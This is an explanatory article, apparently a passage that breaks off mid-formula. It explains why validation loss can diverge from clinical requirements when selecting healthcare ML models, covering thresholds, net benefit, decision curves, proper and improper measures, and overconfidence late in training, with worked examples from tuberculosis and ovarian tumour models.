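# Validation loss and clinical goals in healthcare machine learning: why they diverge, and when to select models by another figure of merit

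## Training loss, validation loss and clinical requirements

A medical machine-learning model turns data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, into a score for how likely a disease is. Developers usually train many versions, with different settings and for different lengths of time, and by convention keep the one with the lowest validation loss. This is the function that training minimised, computed on data not used to fit the model. Choosing this way requires no extra effort and often works well. But a clinic may want a model that finds nine in ten tuberculosis cases without sending half of the healthy people for further tests, and the version with the lowest validation loss may not be the one that comes closest to this.

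### Fitting the weights

*Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network from Google that reads a chest X-ray and returns a score for active tuberculosis. The team used a training set of 160,187 images to fit the weights, the internal numbers that determine the score, and a validation set of 3,258 images to choose among versions of the network. They held back a test set of 1,262 images, one per patient, until the end. Of these patients, 217 had tuberculosis.

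The word "validation" causes confusion between disciplines because machine-learning developers use a validation set to choose a model, while medical statisticians use "validation" to mean evaluating a model already chosen. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explicitly excludes model selection from internal validation.

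When there are few patients, developers often replace the fixed validation set with cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts and train five times, leaving out a different part each time, so that every patient is used once for validation.

Fitting needs a training loss. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual one is cross-entropy, also known as log loss. If *y* is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it, and *p* is the model's predicted probability of disease, the loss over *n* cases is

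$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

A sick patient with a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum. The same patient adds 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the sum heavily. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect *L*, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many thousands of times.

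The usefulness of a training loss also depends on the accuracy of the labels. The developers of the tuberculosis model had no test result for 150,510 of its training images, about 94%, and labelled them with an earlier version of the model. On those images, the training loss measured agreement with the earlier version's predictions. The developers required laboratory confirmation of the positive cases in the validation and test sets.

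### Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration

A score becomes a decision only at a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to decide between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. Among 894 women the result was:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
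|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10% or more | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) |
| Predicted risk below 10% | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients, here women with a benign tumour, whom it does not flag (296 of 460, or 64%). A higher threshold would spare some of the 164 flagged women with benign tumours a needless operation, but the model would then miss more cancers than the 20 it misses now.

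The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Choosing a threshold means choosing one point on this curve, the operating point, and the choice can matter as much as the model. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied a commercial X-ray reader in a tuberculosis screening programme in Uganda. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 they estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At 0.1 the same software, with the same weights, gave 89.9% and 83.6%. (People who scored below 0.1 gave no sputum,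 so both pairs rest on an assumption that 0.1% of them would have tested positive.)

Calibration is a separate property, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. ADNEX's risks for the 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434. The AUC does not measure this mismatch because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. Cross-entropy would get much worse, because it combines calibration and how well the scores separate the sick from the healthy into a single number.

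### Choosing a version, then a threshold

The Google developers had to set their tuberculosis model's hyperparameters before training it. One was the dropout rate, the fraction of the network that is randomly switched off at each training step to discourage memorising. Training then produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model from successive stages, and developers have to choose one.

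For both choices, Kazemzadeh and colleagues used AUC on the validation set instead of validation loss. They computed it only over the range of sensitivities at which radiologists work, to avoid rewarding a model for its performance outside customary practice, and kept the versions with the highest value. They then fixed a threshold of 0.45, again on the validation set, before running the model on any test image. On the test set, the model reached 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity, while nine radiologists in India averaged 75% and 84%.

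In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024) tested an updated version of the model at three health facilities in Lusaka, Zambia. They used 493 pilot patients to set a new threshold of 0.305, aiming for the World Health Organization's target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. In the main analysis of 1,827 patients from the same clinics, the model reached 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity, narrowly missing the sensitivity target.

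### Three roles for one function

*Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates three roles that are easily confused. The training loss produces the candidate models, the selection criterion ranks them on validation data, and the target metric measures how well the selected model performs on test data. The Google team used a different function for each role.

Many projects do not use separate functions to train a model, select it and assess it against clinical requirements. *Beyond validation loss* (Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues, 2026) observes that software frameworks such as PyTorch automatically apply the training loss to the validation set, so the same function is used for training and selection unless developers change it. Sometimes they also use it to assess clinical performance. Apicella and colleagues note that developers usually have theoretical grounds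 for their training loss and target metric but often pick the selection criterion by habit or rule of thumb.

Only the training loss has to be differentiable, with a usable slope with respect to the weights. Sensitivity doesn't have one. At a 10% risk threshold, for example, ADNEX detected 414 of 434 cancers and missed 20. If a small change in the weights raised the predicted risk of one of the missed women from 6% to 7%, sensitivity would stay the same. It would jump to 415 out of 434 once her risk reached 10%. The slope of sensitivity is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so a training procedure that follows slopes cannot use it. Cross-entropy falls a little with every small improvement, including the one from 6% to 7%.

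Model selection does not require gradients, so the selection criterion can be any figure of merit that a program can compute from the model's outputs and the patients' records, such as sensitivity at a fixed specificity, the cost per case found, or a measure that first combines several images into one prediction per patient. A developer with 40 checkpoints, each saved after an epoch (one pass through the training data), computes the criterion on the validation set for each checkpoint and keeps the one with the best value. Hyperparameter settings can be compared in the same way.

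In *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment*, Huang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "loss-metric mismatch" to describe how default losses are not always good approximations to the metrics used to judge a model. They illustrated it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where the curve of training cross-entropy over ten runs differed in shape and noise from the curves of two test metrics. This comparison mixes the gap between loss and metric with the gap between training and test data. They addressed the mismatch by adjusting the training loss during training. Apicella and colleagues apply the idea to model selection, where a criterion such as validation cross-entropy can suffer from the same mismatch.

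### What clinical requirements contain

Clinical requirements can be quite specific. Delahunt and colleagues worked on a model that distinguishes twin from single pregnancies in ultrasound sweeps, for places without trained sonographers. After consulting clinicians, they set a minimum specificity of 90%, so the part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate above 10% was of no clinical interest, however high the sensitivity.

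For tuberculosis, WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) give minimum figures for three kinds of test:

| Kind of screening test | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone, high accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Used with a second screening test | 90% | 60% |
| Used alone, for hard-to-reach groups | 60% | 98% |

These figures came from modelling, followed by expert and public consultation. The modellers generally required screening and diagnosis together to find at least 60% of existing cases, or 50% for the third kind of test. They also generally required that about 5% of the people sent for a diagnostic test have the disease, in populations where as few as 1% do. For example, among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 9 sick and 198 healthy people, so a little over 4% of those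 sent on are ill. A test with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 6 sick and about 20 healthy people. The second test misses more cases but requires an eighth as many follow-up tests, which may make it preferable where laboratories are far away.

Whether Google's 2021 model is accurate enough depends on which clinical requirement is applied, although its cross-entropy on the test images is the same in each case. With its threshold adjusted to give 90% sensitivity on the combined test set, the model had a specificity of 77%. That met the WHO target of the time, which was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It would also meet the 2025 minimum for a test used with a second one, but not the minimum for a high-accuracy test used alone.

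Standard cross-entropy is calculated only from predicted probabilities and true labels. It does not include a decision threshold or what happens to a patient after a positive result. It reflects the share of sick patients in the validation set, which may be far from the 1% in a community screening campaign. It also does not account for how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Clinicians do make this judgement. For example, the 10% threshold for ADNEX amounts to accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour operated on. Net benefit, a measure from decision analysis, includes this ratio in its formula.

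Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum sensitivities and specificities. They argue that a demand such as "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision analysis, because the threshold needed to meet it can vary widely with the prevalence of the disease and the specificity of the model. They extend the objection to the AUC over a restricted range, which would include the Google team's selection criterion. The objection applies only partly to WHO's figures, because the modelling behind them fixed the prevalence and considered the follow-up test. It is stronger when a developer applies the figures in a setting with a different prevalence, where they may poorly reflect what patients need.

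### Selection comes before reporting

Delahunt and colleagues, most of them formerly at Global Health Labs, a non-commercial developer of diagnostics for poor countries, propose writing the clinical requirement as a figure of merit and using it to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints. They cite some ten earlier publications, many by clinicians, that criticize standard machine-learning metrics for missing what matters in care. All of these, they observe, concern how to report the performance of a finished, locked model. By then the developers have already chosen the hyperparameters and the checkpoint, usually by validation loss, and may have discarded a version that a better metric would have favored. Delahunt and colleagues support their proposal with two experiments, one on the hyperparameters of a detector of coagulated blood and one on when to stop training the twin detector.

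They know of only one previous example, a 2024 project on blood tests for acute infection and sepsis. The Google tuberculosis model is a large, earlier example. But its developers did not report what they would have selected using validation loss, so their paper shows that the method is practicable but not whether it helped.

*Beyond validation loss* argues partly from logic that a model steered by a measure other than the figure of merit is "by definition" heading for a different optimum. This is hard to dispute on the validation set, because selecting by the figure of merit picks the version that scores highest on it there. The advantage may not hold for new patients. A sensitivity computed from 30 sick people changes by more than three percentage points when one of them crosses the threshold, so a lead of that size on the validation set may be luck.

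## How a loss weighs decision thresholds that the clinic never uses

Even on a validation set large enough to rule out luck, the model with the lowest validation loss can be the wrong one for a clinic. A clinic acts at one threshold or within a fairly narrow range, but cross-entropy, or log loss, is a sum over every threshold from 0 to 100%, including many at which no doctor would make a decision. One model may have the lower total because it does well at those thresholds, while another does better at the ones the clinic uses.

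### From two harms to a threshold

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient whose risk of disease is *p*. Treatment can stand for any action, such as a biopsy or a referral. Let *F* be the harm of treating a healthy patient and *M* the harm of missing a sick one, each compared with the right decision. Treating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not treating has an expected harm of *pM*. The two are equal at

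$$p_t=\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold probability is the risk above which the doctor should treat and below which the doctor should not. It depends only on how harmful a missed case is relative to an unnecessary intervention. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which puts the threshold at 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The calculation also works backwards. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers and colleagues (2008) describe a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his cancer risk were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

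Doctors do not all agree on the ratio. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour operated on, compared with up to 1.5 at 40%.

Van Calster and colleagues warn against using a statistic to choose the threshold instead. A common shortcut is to maximise the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which amounts to setting the threshold at the prevalence of the disease. Among the 894 women in the ADNEX data, 49% had a malignant tumour, so using the shortcut would mean treating a missed cancer as barely worse than a needless advanced operation.

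### Net benefit and decision curves

Once there is a threshold, true and false positives can go on one scale. With *N* patients, *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives, the net benefit is

$$\text{NB}(p_t)=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

In this calculation, the threshold determines which patients count as positive, and its odds determine how many false positives cancel out one true positive. At a threshold of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives at that threshold, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443.

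For comparison, giving every woman the advanced operation would have a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to none would have a net benefit of 0. ADNEX's advantage of 0.014 over operating on everyone is equivalent to either 14 more correctly treated cancers per 1,000 women, with no extra needless operations, or 130 fewer needless operations per 1,000 women, with no extra missed cancers.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the decision threshold over the range clinicians consider reasonable, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX's curve lay above both lines at thresholds from 5% to 40%. When the curves of two models cross, the better model depends on the threshold.

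### Why true probabilities win at every threshold

An equivalent way to keep score is to count costs. For a threshold *c*, let a false alarm cost *c* and a missed case cost 1 − *c*, which are in the right ratio to make *c* the threshold. With *FN* missed cases, the cost per patient is

$$R(c)=c\,\frac{FP}{N}+(1-c)\,\frac{FN}{N}$$

If *π* is the prevalence, net benefit equals *π* − *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*), so at any single threshold *c*, the model with the lowest *R*(*c*) also has the highest net benefit.

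For a patient whose true risk is *r*, treating has an expected harm of *c*(1 − *r*) and not treating has an expected harm of (1 − *c*)*r*, so treating is less harmful exactly when *r* is greater than *c*. A model that outputs the true risk therefore leads to the less harmful decision for every patient at every threshold, and no other model using the same information can do better on average. It also has the lowest expected log loss. If developers had such a model among their candidates, and enough validation data to recognise it, they would select it whether they used log loss or net benefit.

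This kind of disagreement can therefore arise only with imperfect models, but all real models are imperfect. Good calibration is not enough to prevent it. For example, suppose a model groups people with a 2% risk together with people with a 30% risk, and predicts the group's correct average risk for everyone in it. The model is calibrated, but it still leads to wrong decisions for some of them at any threshold between 2% and 30%.

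### The loss as a sum over thresholds

The link between log loss and these decisions is a result known as the Schervish representation, after a 1989 paper by the statistician Mark Schervish. One patient is enough to see how it works. Suppose a model gives a sick patient a risk of *p*. At every threshold below *p* the doctor treats, which is correct and costs nothing. At every threshold *c* above *p* the doctor misses the case, at a cost of 1 − *c*. Give each threshold a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) and add up the costs:

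$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,\frac{dc}{c(1-c)}=\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\log p$$

This is exactly what a sick patient adds to the log loss. For a healthy patient the errors are false alarms at the thresholds below *p*, and the same sum comes to −log(1 − *p*). Averaging over all patients gives

$$\text{log loss}=\int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score}=\int_0^1 2\,R(c)\,dc$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives it by giving every decision threshold the same weight. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks the corresponding result for log loss numerically in a simulated betting game. The weighted area between the cost curves of a forecast and an all-knowing forecast matched the difference in their log scores to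 four decimal places.

The result extends to all proper losses, those whose expected value is lowest for the true probabilities. Under some technical conditions, each is a weighted sum of decision costs, and they differ only in the weights. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, loosely compare this to how a Fourier transform represents a signal as a sum of simple waves.

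For log loss, the weight is 4 at a threshold of 50%, 11 at 10% and 101 at 1%. The range from 0.1% to 1% has as much total weight as the range from 10% to 53%. This is partly offset because a false alarm adds very little to *R*(*c*) when the threshold is very low. But a sick patient with a predicted risk of 1% still adds 4.6 to the loss, and half of that comes from thresholds between 1% and 10%. A clinic that acts at 20% would miss this patient whether the prediction was 1% or 10%.

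Choosing another proper loss changes the weights on decision thresholds, but doesn't make them reflect the thresholds the clinic uses. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that the Brier score and the log score rank two real forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, in opposite orders. It finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another.

Accuracy and the AUC also weight decision thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy puts all its weight on one cost ratio, at which a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. For a calibrated model, the AUC averages costs over thresholds that follow the distribution of the model's own scores, so the weights differ between models with different score distributions. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review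 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers used accuracy for binary classifiers, while papers at the third, which is devoted to health, favoured the AUC.

### Two calibrated models in opposite orders

The weights can change which model a developer selects. In a constructed example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Two models each divide the patients into a high-risk and a low-risk group, and give each group its correct average risk.

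| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 50 patients at 90% (45 cases) | 300 patients at 28.3% (85 cases) |
| Low-risk group | 950 patients at 5.8% (55 cases) | 700 patients at 2.1% (15 cases) |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.251 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.076 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Net benefit at a 50% threshold | 0.040 | 0 |

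A developer who selects by validation loss keeps A, which is a mistake for a clinic with a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, B finds 40 more cases than A but raises 210 more false alarms. Nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case, so the 210 offset about 23 cases, and B is still ahead by the equivalent of 17 cases per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 50%, A is better. It finds 45 cases with only five false alarms, while B has no net benefit because its predicted risks are all below 50% and it flags nobody.

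The decision curves cross at a threshold of 16%. B is better from 2.1% to 16%, and A is better from 16% to 90%. Below 2.1% both models flag everyone, and above 90% both flag no one, so their decisions are the same. In the Schervish representation of log loss, thresholds below 16% contribute 0.028 in favour of B and thresholds above 16% contribute 0.053 in favour of A, which leaves A ahead by 0.025. If the plausible thresholds were the 5% to 40% that clinicians gave for ADNEX, about four fifths of A's lead would come from thresholds outside that range.

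AUC would select B, but it is not a safer criterion in general, because a clinic with a threshold of 50% needs A. The conflict arises only because the decision curves cross. If one model had the higher net benefit at every threshold, every proper loss would rank it first, and validation loss would be as good a criterion for the clinic as any other.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, constructed a similar conflict for surgeons deciding whether to remove lymph nodes next to a tumour. Cancer is present in the nodes of 20% of patients. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing healthy nodes does relatively little harm, so they consider a threshold of 5%. A specific test has 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a sensitive test has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. If the predicted risk for each test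 result is the share of patients with that result who have cancer in the nodes, the specific test has the better Brier score (0.117 against 0.139) and the better log loss (0.393 against 0.418). But at the 5% threshold, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test only 0.098, which is less than the 0.158 from removing the nodes of every patient.

Their second conflict involves two poorly calibrated models that separate the sick from the healthy equally well. The model that underestimated risk had a better Brier score than the one that overestimated it (0.154 against 0.171). But at a 5% threshold, the overestimating model had the higher net benefit (0.158 against 0.148) because it missed fewer cases. Assel and colleagues conclude that the Brier score does not measure clinical value and recommend net benefit.

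### Keeping only the plausible thresholds

Flores, Schiff and colleagues agree that a proper loss covers implausible thresholds, but they propose a different solution, which is to leave those thresholds out of the sum. Clinicians choose a lower bound *a* and an upper bound *b*, as they would for a decision curve. The developer then raises every predicted risk below *a* to *a*, lowers every predicted risk above *b* to *b*, and computes the ordinary log loss of these clipped predictions. Subtracting the log loss of a perfect model, clipped in the same way, gives the weighted loss over only the thresholds between *a* and *b*. The subtracted term is the same for all models on the same patients, so the developer can skip the subtraction when ranking models.

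With bounds of 5% and 20%, the restricted log loss is 0.077 for model A and 0.058 for model B, so B now ranks first, as it does by net benefit at 10%. With bounds of 5% and 40%, the losses are 0.116 for A and 0.121 for B, and A is narrowly ahead again. Even restricted to plausible thresholds, a loss can select the wrong model for a hospital that acts at 10%, because it also counts performance at thresholds used by other hospitals, such as 35%. Where the threshold is known, net benefit at that threshold is the more direct criterion.

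Flores and colleagues also applied their method to real data on breast cancer risk from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Doctors can offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The team compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They modified one XGBoost version during training to target a 2% threshold.

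| | Log loss, all thresholds | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost aimed at 2% | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model was clearly the worst over all thresholds but the best over the range that doctors might use. Moderate changes to the bounds of that range did not alter this result. Selecting by validation loss would have eliminated the model. Because the case comes from a single dataset and a model built to demonstrate the effect, we can infer little from it about how often ordinary candidates, such as successive checkpoints of one network, would rank differently under the two measures.

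*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) covers a range of thresholds in another way, replacing the equal weights of the Brier score with a curve that gives more weight to the thresholds of clinical interest. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners cannot easily choose or justify the parameter that sets the curve's spread, whereas they can name the two bounds of a range.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, integrates net benefit over a range of thresholds. Because net benefit equals *π* − *R*(*c*)/(1 − *c*), averaging it gives each threshold *c* a weight of 1/(1 − *c*), so a threshold of 50% counts almost twice as much as one of 5%. Flores and colleagues also object that net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1, while patients with different thresholds may disagree about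 that value, since some mind the side effects of treatment more than others. Over a narrow range the weights hardly differ, and the choice between these averages should rarely matter.

All these methods assume that the clinic can decide about each patient separately. If an intensive care unit has ten free beds, whether a patient gets one depends on who else needs one. For such cases, Flores and colleagues recommend measures computed from the ten highest scores, such as the share that belong to sick patients.

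### When the prevalence changes

A threshold expresses a ratio of harms, which can stay the same when a model moves from a hospital to a village, even though the prevalence of disease usually changes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the ratio of harms and averages net benefit over a range of prevalences.

They first correct the predicted risks. If the prevalence changes from *π* to *π*′, Bayes' rule turns a risk *r* into a new risk *r*′ with

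$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose models A and B move from a clinic where 10% of patients are ill to a screening campaign where 1% are. Correcting for the new prevalence divides all odds by 11. The predicted risk in B's high-risk group falls from 28.3% to 3.5%, so at a threshold of 10% B no longer flags anyone and its net benefit is 0. The risk in A's high-risk group falls from 90% to 45%, so A still flags that group and has a net benefit of 0.0039, out of a possible 0.01. A is now the better model, although the ratio of harms has not changed. The two models have equal net benefit at a prevalence of about 6%. Net benefit computed on validation data with the wrong share of sick patients can therefore select the wrong model, as log loss can.

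Developers often do not know the new prevalence exactly. Flores and colleagues therefore ask experts for lower and upper bounds on it and average over the range between them, evenly on the log-odds scale. On this scale, about half of the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 lies below 1 in 1,000. As with a range of thresholds, the average reduces to a clipped log loss computed on the corrected scores.

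The method assumes that sick people in the new population resemble sick people in the old one, and that the same is true of healthy people. Flores and colleagues argue that this holds in many clinical settings, but it is doubtful where screening finds earlier and milder disease than hospital doctors see. The team also does not resolve the practical case where both the prevalence and the ratio of harms are uncertain, which makes the formulas hard to compute and interpret.

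As an illustration, Flores and colleagues used a standard severity score to predict death in hospital in the public part of eICU, an intensive-care database. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients. But the predicted risks were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients, a difference the AUC does not measure. A log loss over a range of prevalences measures both effects in the same unit. Flores and colleagues caution that the public data include too few African American patients, and too few deaths, to generalise from the result.

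### Measures that reward wrong probabilities

The case for a clinical figure of merit has a weak side. Log loss gives weight to irrelevant thresholds, but it is hard to fool, and many clinical-looking measures are easy to fool. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, the version of their guidance that appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, judge 32 measures by two criteria. The first is properness, meaning that no wrong set of probabilities has a better expected value than the true one. The second is a clear focus. A measure should either describe statistical performance alone or account correctly for the costs of wrong decisions. The preprint lists the verdicts one by one:

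| | Clear focus | Mixed focus |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly proper: only the true probabilities are best | 10 measures, including log loss and the Brier score | none |
| Semi-proper: some wrong probabilities do equally well | 7 measures, including AUC, calibration slope, net benefit and expected cost | area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUC |
| Improper: some wrong probabilities do better | 12 measures, including accuracy, sensitivity and specificity | F1 |

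F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, is the only measure that fails both criteria. It doesn't count true negatives, the healthy people whom a model correctly classifies as negative. The results in the bottom row apply to a fixed, clinically meaningful threshold. Some of these measures become semi-proper when the threshold is 50% or equal to the prevalence.

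Van Calster and colleagues show the effect of improper measures by recalibrating ADNEX, which had underestimated the risks in their 894 women. Recalibration raised the predicted risks without changing their order. Log loss improved from 0.41 to 0.38 per woman, but F1 at the 10% threshold fell from 0.82 to 0.76, and accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. More women now passed the threshold, so the model found about 13 more cancers and caused about 105 more needless advanced operations. If finding one cancer is worth nine needless operations, this is a very slight gain. Net benefit accordingly rose from 0.443 to 0.444, but a developer who selected by F1 would have rejected the recalibrated model.

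Their simulation gives a more drastic example, with 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, a prevalence of 30% and a decision threshold of 10%. One distorted model divides all true risks below the prevalence by ten and pushes the others towards 100%. Patients with true risks between 10% and 30% then fall below the threshold, so in effect the doctor acts at a threshold of 30%. The distorted model scores higher than the true probabilities on F1 (0.563 against 0.500) and accuracy (68% against 41%), but its net benefit is lower (0.183 against 0.231), and also lower than the 0.227 from treating everyone. Sensitivity alone is even easier to inflate, because a model that gives every patient a risk of 100% has perfect sensitivity.

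The objection does not apply to every measure built from sensitivity and specificity. If developers compute sensitivity at a fixed specificity, and set each candidate model's threshold to achieve that specificity, the result depends only on the order of the scores, so distortions that preserve the order do not affect it. The partial AUC of Delahunt and colleagues has the same property, which is why it is classed as semi-proper. Van Calster and colleagues instead fault it for its mixed focus, because it accounts for misclassification costs indirectly, through a minimum specificity.

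Net benefit also avoids the worst of the problem, since no distortion of the true risks can raise its expected value. But it does not change when a distortion leaves every patient on the same side of the threshold. Another model in the simulation divides the risks below 10% by ten and raises all others to at least 91%. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.231, the same as for the true probabilities, although its log loss is higher (1.23 against 0.53). If the clinic later moved its threshold to 30%, this model would still flag the same patients. Based on the simulation's figures, its net benefit would be about 0.04, against 0.11 for the true probabilities. A log loss restricted to thresholds from 5% to 40% would have differed between the two, because that range includes both thresholds.

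Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for judging finished models, for which they prefer to report discrimination, calibration and net benefit separately. They consider proper overall measures, such as log loss and the Brier score, more useful for selecting and comparing models. That advice is reasonable for a developer who does not yet know what threshold clinics will use. But once a clinic has settled on 10%, following the advice would lead the developer to choose model A over model B.

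## Why validation loss can rise while a model still gets better at its task

Models A and B were both well calibrated, but neural networks late in training often are not. This is a second reason validation loss can diverge from clinical usefulness. The loss can rise for many epochs while the model separates sick from healthy patients as well as before, or better. A developer who interprets the rise as overfitting may then keep a checkpoint from too early in the run.

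### How training makes a model overconfident

Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk for 100 patients, and 90 of them turn out to be ill. The mean log loss for these patients is 0.325. Doubling their log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), raises the odds from 9:1 to 81:1 and the predicted risk to 98.8%. The loss for each of the 90 sick patients falls from 0.105 to 0.012, but the loss for each of the 10 healthy patients rises from 2.30 to 4.41, so the mean rises to 0.452.

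If the same doubling applies to every patient, their ranking doesn't change, and neither do the ROC curve, the AUC or the sensitivity at any fixed specificity. Whether this harms patients depends on how the clinic uses the score. A correct risk of 20% would become 5.9%, so a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more would not treat that patient. But a clinic that sets its threshold from the model's own scores, such as the score that 10% of healthy patients exceed, would flag the same people as before.

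Training tends to stretch the log-odds in this way. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, greater confidence still lowers the training loss. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and tracked its log loss and error rate on test images. Both dropped at epoch 250, when the team cut the training step size to a tenth. The log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

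Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the speed of this process in a simple case, logistic regression without regularisation on training data that a linear rule can separate perfectly. After *t* training steps the weights are roughly

$$\mathbf{w}(t)\approx\hat{\mathbf{w}}\,\log t$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The weights never stop growing, because larger weights always lower the training loss a little more. Going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log *t*, so it roughly doubles every patient's log-odds, as in the example above. A validation patient on the wrong side of the dividing line then adds about twice as much to the loss. Patients on the right side add less and less, but their contribution cannot fall below zero. If even one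 validation patient stays on the wrong side, the validation loss must eventually rise.

Meanwhile the direction of the weights, which alone determines the order of the patients, approaches $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ slowly, with an error that shrinks as 1/log *t*. The order can therefore still be improving long after the training loss is near zero. The theorem proves that validation loss can rise while training is still useful, but it doesn't carry over directly to a deep network that reads ultrasound videos. Soudry and colleagues also point out that other training algorithms, such as the popular Adam, settle on different directions.

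Wrong labels add to the problem. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) argue that a network keeps learning general patterns from correctly labelled cases even while it memorises the mislabelled ones. As the network grows more confident, its loss rises on new cases that resemble the mislabelled ones, although its error rate may still be falling. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the human labels were wrong, the network became more overconfident during training. Their definition of label noise also covers inputs that do not contain enough information to determine the label. An X-ray taken before an infection becomes visible is noisy in this sense even if the laboratory result used as its label is correct, so the effect should be common in diagnosis.

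### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper loss has two parts, and overconfidence affects only one of them. Take all the patients to whom a model gives the same risk *p*, and let *c* be the share of them who are ill. Their mean log loss is

$$\underbrace{c\log\frac{c}{p}+(1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{1-p}}_{\text{calibration error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\bigl[-c\log c-(1-c)\log(1-c)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

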